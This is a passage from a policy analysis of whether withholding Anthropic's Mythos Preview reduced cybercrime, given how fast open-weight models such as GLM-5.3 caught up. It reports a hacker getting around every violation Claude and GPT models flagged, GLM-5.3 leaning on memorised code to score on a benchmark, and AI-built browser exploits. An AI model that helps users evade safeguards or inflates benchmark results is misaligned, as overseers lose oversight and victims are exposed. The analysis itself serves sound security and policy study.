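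The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a broader test, with 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from mistakes. It refused none of the scenarios, completed three at least once and failed the other ten every time, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen closed models begin to make the same progress with GPT-5.2, which was released eight months before GLM-5.3's parameters.

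### Estimates of the capability lag

Researchers usually estimate capability lag by testing an open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, with problems for people with no security background, problems for experts, and levels in between. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

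The other was The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which each model attempted ten times. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sticking to a long plan. AISI also treats this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

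AISI's overall estimate of the lag between open and closed models is therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached on that index six to seven months earlier. Positive Technologies gives a wider range of five to thirteen months.

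These estimates differ partly because they use different tests. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models in general ability by only four months on average since January 2026, so a new open-weight model may be closer to them at ordinary programming or writing than at hacking. The shorter estimate is probably more relevant to a fraudster who needs a website.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much worse the available model is. Suppose ability doubles every *d* months and the open-weight model is *t* months behind. Its ability, as a share of the best closed model's, is then

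2^(−*t*/*d*)

A criminal could gain more from using the best closed model even as other models' lag behind it shrinks. Suppose, using invented figures, that ability doubles every 12 months. A model eight months behind would then have 63% of the best model's ability. If progress sped up so that ability doubled every four months, a model five months behind would have only 42%. Hacking ability did jump sharply in April 2026, just as the lag was shrinking.

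AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match that jump. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on ExploitBench 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This gap of less than five months is toward the short end of AISI's range. Closed models had improved again by the end of the year. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every attempt, and nobody has shown that an open-weight model can do the same.

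### Similar scores and criminal value

ExploitBench gives the model a flaw to start with, but a criminal has to find one that can still be exploited, get the exploit onto a victim's computer and make money from what it steals. Two models with the same ExploitBench score could differ a lot in how well they do any of these other steps.

CyberGym tests whether a model can find security flaws that are already known, and Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on it. The company noze points out that in the CyberGym study, using AI to look for new flaws produced 759 crashes, but people who checked these by hand confirmed only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, or about 1%. A criminal without the skill to do this checking might get little from a model with a high score.

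A model can also score higher because it remembers code from its training. Researchers at Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model used remembered code to help it see what had changed. It would have no such memory of a company's private software. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so it isn't clear whether this makes GLM-5.3 look closer to them in ability than it is.

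A more realistic experiment had mixed results. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 against browsers during the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, each time building a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

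Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on them. GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview on a benchmark made from flaws in Chrome, but success against one part of the browser was not enough to compromise the whole. The researchers caution that the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

Benchmarks can also understate how useful an open-weight model is to an intruder compared with a closed one, because testers usually switch off the safeguards that criminals face when they use a closed model. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, refused nothing in Irregular's scenarios.

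### Access, effort and the risk of detection

The first premise of the substitution argument is therefore true for many crimes but was false for some of the hardest ones between April and August. The second premise, that criminals can get the alternative, is mostly true. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware, but criminals can rent the hardware or pay a company that already runs the model. None of the providers that Epoch AI's researchers used, including Z.ai, refused their requests. The researchers had described their work as a security exercise, but they say that it otherwise looked just like a real attack.

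Price is seldom an obstacle. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts help if failures are random, but not if the weaker model gets stuck at the same step every time.

Ease of use is a weaker part of the argument. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including early tests and building a realistic environment, before it could run attacks for $1,000 each. Few criminals would invest that much in an uncertain project. But one group could invest it and sell the result, and tools such as Artex already spare users some of the work. Mythos Preview users would also have needed tools, so only part of this cost comes from having to switch models.

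Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the risk of detection gives hackers a reason to prefer open-weight models. He says hackers who used the best hosted models had to accept that the provider kept records of their methods and targets, which defenders could study once they discovered an attack. A group could avoid this by running GLM-5.2 privately on eight Nvidia H200 processors. Saxe expects an underground trade in access to such models, so customers won't need their own processors.

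If Saxe is right, criminals may prefer an open-weight model even when it is somewhat worse, and withholding a hosted model will affect them less than its test scores suggest. But those who buy access to an open-weight model from another criminal would still have to trust the seller, who can read their requests if he runs the server, and police can seize that server.

Many hackers also seem not to worry much about leaving records. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes one who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations, and the hacker got around all of them. OALABS Research learned the details from files on a hacked computer that the attacker was using, not from the AI companies.

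This case shows that monitoring doesn't deter everyone, but we can't tell from it how many people monitoring does deter, because hackers who avoid Claude for fear of being caught don't appear in accounts of crimes committed with Claude. Saxe's claim that record-keeping had limited criminals' use of AI is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

### What a delay is worth

Even if every premise eventually becomes true, criminals have to wait. The benefit of withholding a model is roughly

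*G* × *T* + *F* − *L*

*G* is the extra harm criminals could do each month with the withheld model instead of the best alternative, and *T* is the number of months until an alternative catches up. *F* is the later harm defenders prevent by fixing flaws in the meantime. *L* is the harm other defenders fail to prevent because they lack access to the model.

This example uses the 2026 releases and invented damage figures. Suppose criminals could have done $100 million of damage a month if anyone had been able to download Mythos Preview in April. Suppose also that they could do $70 million a month with the open-weight models available then, $80 million with GLM-5.2, and $100 million with GLM-5.3.

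| Period in 2026 | Months | Best alternative | Gap per month | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 16 June | 2.3 | Earlier open-weight models | $30 million | $69 million |
| 16 June to 28 August | 2.4 | GLM-5.2 | $20 million | $48 million |

The delay prevents $117 million of damage. If Project Glasswing's fixes prevent another $60 million later, but defenders without access fail to prevent $40 million, the net benefit is $137 million. Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks accounts for about $9 million of this. The table leaves out Kimi K3, which would have narrowed the gap in August.

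For phishing emails, *G* is probably close to zero, so a long delay would achieve almost nothing. For breaking into banks, it could be much larger than in the example. The total would become negative if defenders without access would have used the model to prevent more than $177 million of damage, which is why the dispute over Mythos Preview is partly about who should have been allowed to use it.

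The example also compares withholding the model with letting everyone download it, which Anthropic was never likely to do. Its realistic alternative was to sell access with safeguards, and withholding a model is worth less when its safeguards are good. If they would have prevented three-quarters of the extra damage anyway, the delay would be worth only $29 million and the total at most $49 million. The total could be lower still, because fixing a flaw early is worth less if fewer criminals could have exploited it.

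The value of the fixes is especially hard to estimate. A discovered flaw remains dangerous until the developer repairs it and users install the update. Publishing a fix can even help attackers for a while, as in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, where GLM-5.3 used the fixes to work out where the flaws were. The recent attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla repaired it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make such attacks harder.

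Project Glasswing could therefore have reduced crime in the long run while giving attackers more clues in the short run. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until release and delivering them faster. A company that gives defenders early access to a model could require faster updates in return.

### The policy dispute

Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview was that it gave defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues accept that other developers would eventually match the model, but argue that defenders used the time to find flaws first. A head start can be temporary, so GLM-5.3's release in August doesn't refute this argument. Defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but that count doesn't measure how much crime they prevented. It would be more informative to know how many of these vulnerabilities developers had fixed by 28 August, and how many of the fixed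 ones GLM-5.3 could otherwise have exploited.

Uren considers the debate about restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot. He argues that open-weight models already speed up much of a skilled hacker's work, and that governments should prepare for a time when everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He thinks the hacker who attacked 14 companies could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, which people can run themselves.

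That is probably right about ordinary hacking, where many targets have weak security, although nobody has repeated the attacks with Qwen to check. A delay may still be useful for protecting harder targets. When Uren wrote in late June, GLM-5.2 still scored less than two-fifths as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. He was right that an open-weight rival was coming, but two more months may have mattered to a company that was still fixing its software.

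Saxe objects that most defenders could not use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could monitor for misuse around the clock, while attackers were free to run GLM-5.2 unobserved. He wants the best models to reach security teams and the companies that make their tools, even if some attackers get access too. He also argues that defenders had been fixing newly found flaws much faster than attackers had exploited them.

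This is a good argument for giving more defenders access but a weaker one for releasing the model to everybody, since Anthropic could have admitted many more organisations to Project Glasswing without a public release. But each additional user makes a stolen account or a dishonest employee more likely, and a small company might struggle to prove that it is a defender.

The same disagreement continues over open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its network when an AI system broke in in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If so, a new model helps criminals first even when both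 sides get it on the same day, and delaying its release benefits slow-moving organisations more than a technology company like Hugging Face.

Nathan Lambert doubts that the threat from Mythos Preview was as large as Anthropic and others suggested. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. With little public sign of harm from GLM-5.3 by 6 October, Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. He thought there would have been more incidents, but that existing trends would have sped up rather than risk changing suddenly.

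The lack of attributed attacks is weaker evidence about what criminals could have done with such a model in April than about what they could do in September. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months finding flaws with Mythos Preview. If little happened in September, that head start may have worked, or criminals may never have been able to do much with such a model. Researchers could learn which is more likely by running GLM-5.3 against the April and August versions of important programs. If it succeeded much less often against the August versions, the repairs made in between probably mattered.

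Lambert returned to the question on 30 October, after the rush of disclosed flaws known as "Black October". He largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and he thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive, forced repairs. He also cited Epoch AI's Firefox attack as an example of how much else a criminal needs, since someone still has to get victims to visit the page.

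### Attacks since GLM-5.3

In its November statement, the closest thing to a public attribution, the NCSC partly blamed "cheap, capable open models" for the rise in AI-assisted attacks. This counts against the view that criminals hardly use open-weight models. But the phrase covers many models, and the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, so many of the attackers may not have needed a model as capable as GLM-5.3.

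The attacks with Artex don't settle the question either, because the program works with any language model. Lambert notes that public reports link most known AI attacks to closed models. This may be because closed models are more popular with attackers, but private use of an open-weight model is also much harder to trace.

Some people want governments to go further and ban open-weight releases. Lawfare cites a source close to the Trump administration who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. A ban would benefit these companies commercially because free models compete with theirs. An American ban would do little to stop foreign releases. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with capable open-weight models, and criminals would only have to wait until one of them caught up.

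Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its existing models remain on sale, so criminals keep the access they already have. They can also try OpenAI's models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The pause will reduce crime only if Anthropic's next model can do something useful to criminals that Astra cannot, or if Astra's safeguards are harder to bypass than those Anthropic would otherwise have released.

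If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could match the Astra models at hacking in the first half of 2027. Anthropic's filters would then do nothing to stop criminals from using that level of ability, but they could still limit access to whatever its newer models do better.
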